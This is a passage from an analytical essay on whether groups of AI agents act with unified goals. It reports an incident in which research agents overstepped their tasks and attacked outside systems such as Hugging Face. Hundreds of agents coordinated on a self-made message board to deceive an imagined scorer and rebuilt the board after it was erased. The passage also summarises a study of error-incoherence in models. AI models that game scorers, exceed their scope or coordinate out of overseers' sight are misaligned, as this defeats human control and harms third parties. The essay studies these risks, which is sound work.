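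But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty set-up does not fully explain their behaviour. AISI also could not say exactly when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An instance that thinks it is in a simulation may behave differently from one that does not, even if both have the same goals.

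Variation between instances makes a group safer only if the cautious instances can stop the others, as with the ten commanders who can each use an atomic weapon. At AISI, one agent even made its successors' actions easier, because the accounts it had created were still there.

### Whether errors become more systematic

Controlled experiments can separate chance from consistent tendencies better than incidents can. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question many times and divided their errors into bias, the difference between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance, how widely its answers scatter around that average. For numerical answers, the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. They call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same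 mistake and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

In the invented examples below, the correct answer is 10.

| Answers in four runs | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually sampled at least 30 answers per question from each model. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the measure suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

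Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less systematic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was because harder questions need more reasoning, they compared answers to the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less systematic.

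Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors on every group of questions, but the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

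Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a future AI might lack the unity that Bostrom's argument requires. But the study's models are well behind those of late 2026, and the most capable came from different families, so the study provides little evidence about how coherence changes at the frontier.

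Error-incoherence is also an imperfect measure of unity. An agent may have the same goal in every run but fail in different ways, and those differences would count as variance. The main measurements also require a correct answer for comparison, so they cannot be used to determine what an agent wants when its task does not specify a goal.

Groups can be more consistent than their members. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If one answer has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging 32 such answers reduces the variance to about 0.09 and the error-incoherence to about 9 per cent. This only works if the copies can compare answers before acting, because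 an agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

Averaging does not correct a mistake that every copy makes. The agents on the message board believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to pass this imagined check by deception. They corrected one another on smaller matters, such as failed predictions of when their computers would restart, but not on their shared belief about the scorer.

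Hägele and colleagues expect bias to matter more when developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model will then pursue the wrong target more reliably. They believe their own tasks were mostly free of this problem. ExploitGym had it, because agents were given impossible tasks and a score they could get by cheating. The consistent behaviour on the message board is therefore compatible with the erratic errors in Hägele and colleagues' experiments.

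### Goals, decisions, execution and stability

The evidence that agents share goals is strongest where they faced the same obstacle, and much weaker for a shared final goal that would survive a change of circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. A tendency that depends this much on instructions and software is not a fixed aim that every instance has in every situation.

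A more direct test would be to have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, in different wordings and on different occasions. Contradictions, or cycles like the one in the voting example, would show that no single utility function fits its choices. But consistent answers would show only what the model writes when asked, which can be a poor guide to what it does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it.

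The agents improvised their procedure for making decisions. They used the words HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, and gave each shared file an owner, who alone could change it. When one owner fell silent and its file disappeared, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. Another agent announced a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

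No authority enforced these rules. Agents ignored holds, and in one case somebody overwrote another agent's work while a hold was in force. Agents also could not be sure who was giving an order, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

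The agents therefore executed unevenly, but their weak discipline did not prevent harm. Hundreds of them turned to the attack within hours of learning that it might work, without a vote or common order. They did not need to agree on much, since each could contribute a discovery that the others could use. Neither incident included an operation that required exact timing or long secrecy, which would have been a harder test of unity.

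The message board also shows some stability. Agents passed on notes and working habits, and a later group that found the board after 13 July adopted the habit of signing messages. But the organisation may have depended on a few members. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at about the same time for an unknown, probably external, reason. They included all eleven that the investigators' AI system had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, though the loss of the coordinators was probably not the only reason, since the attack had also produced little of use for deceiving the scorer.

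The habit of building message boards outlasted any one group of agents. Agents in training runs had made an earlier board in May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted the board then in use and erased its messages, but new agents had created another by 8 July. They inherited no messages from the old board, though OpenAI had trained the research model while such boards existed. Their tendency to cooperate could therefore return without any instance surviving to pass it on. A few days of testing cannot show whether this tendency would also survive retraining, or whether the agents would have kept cooperating if they had won something they could not share.
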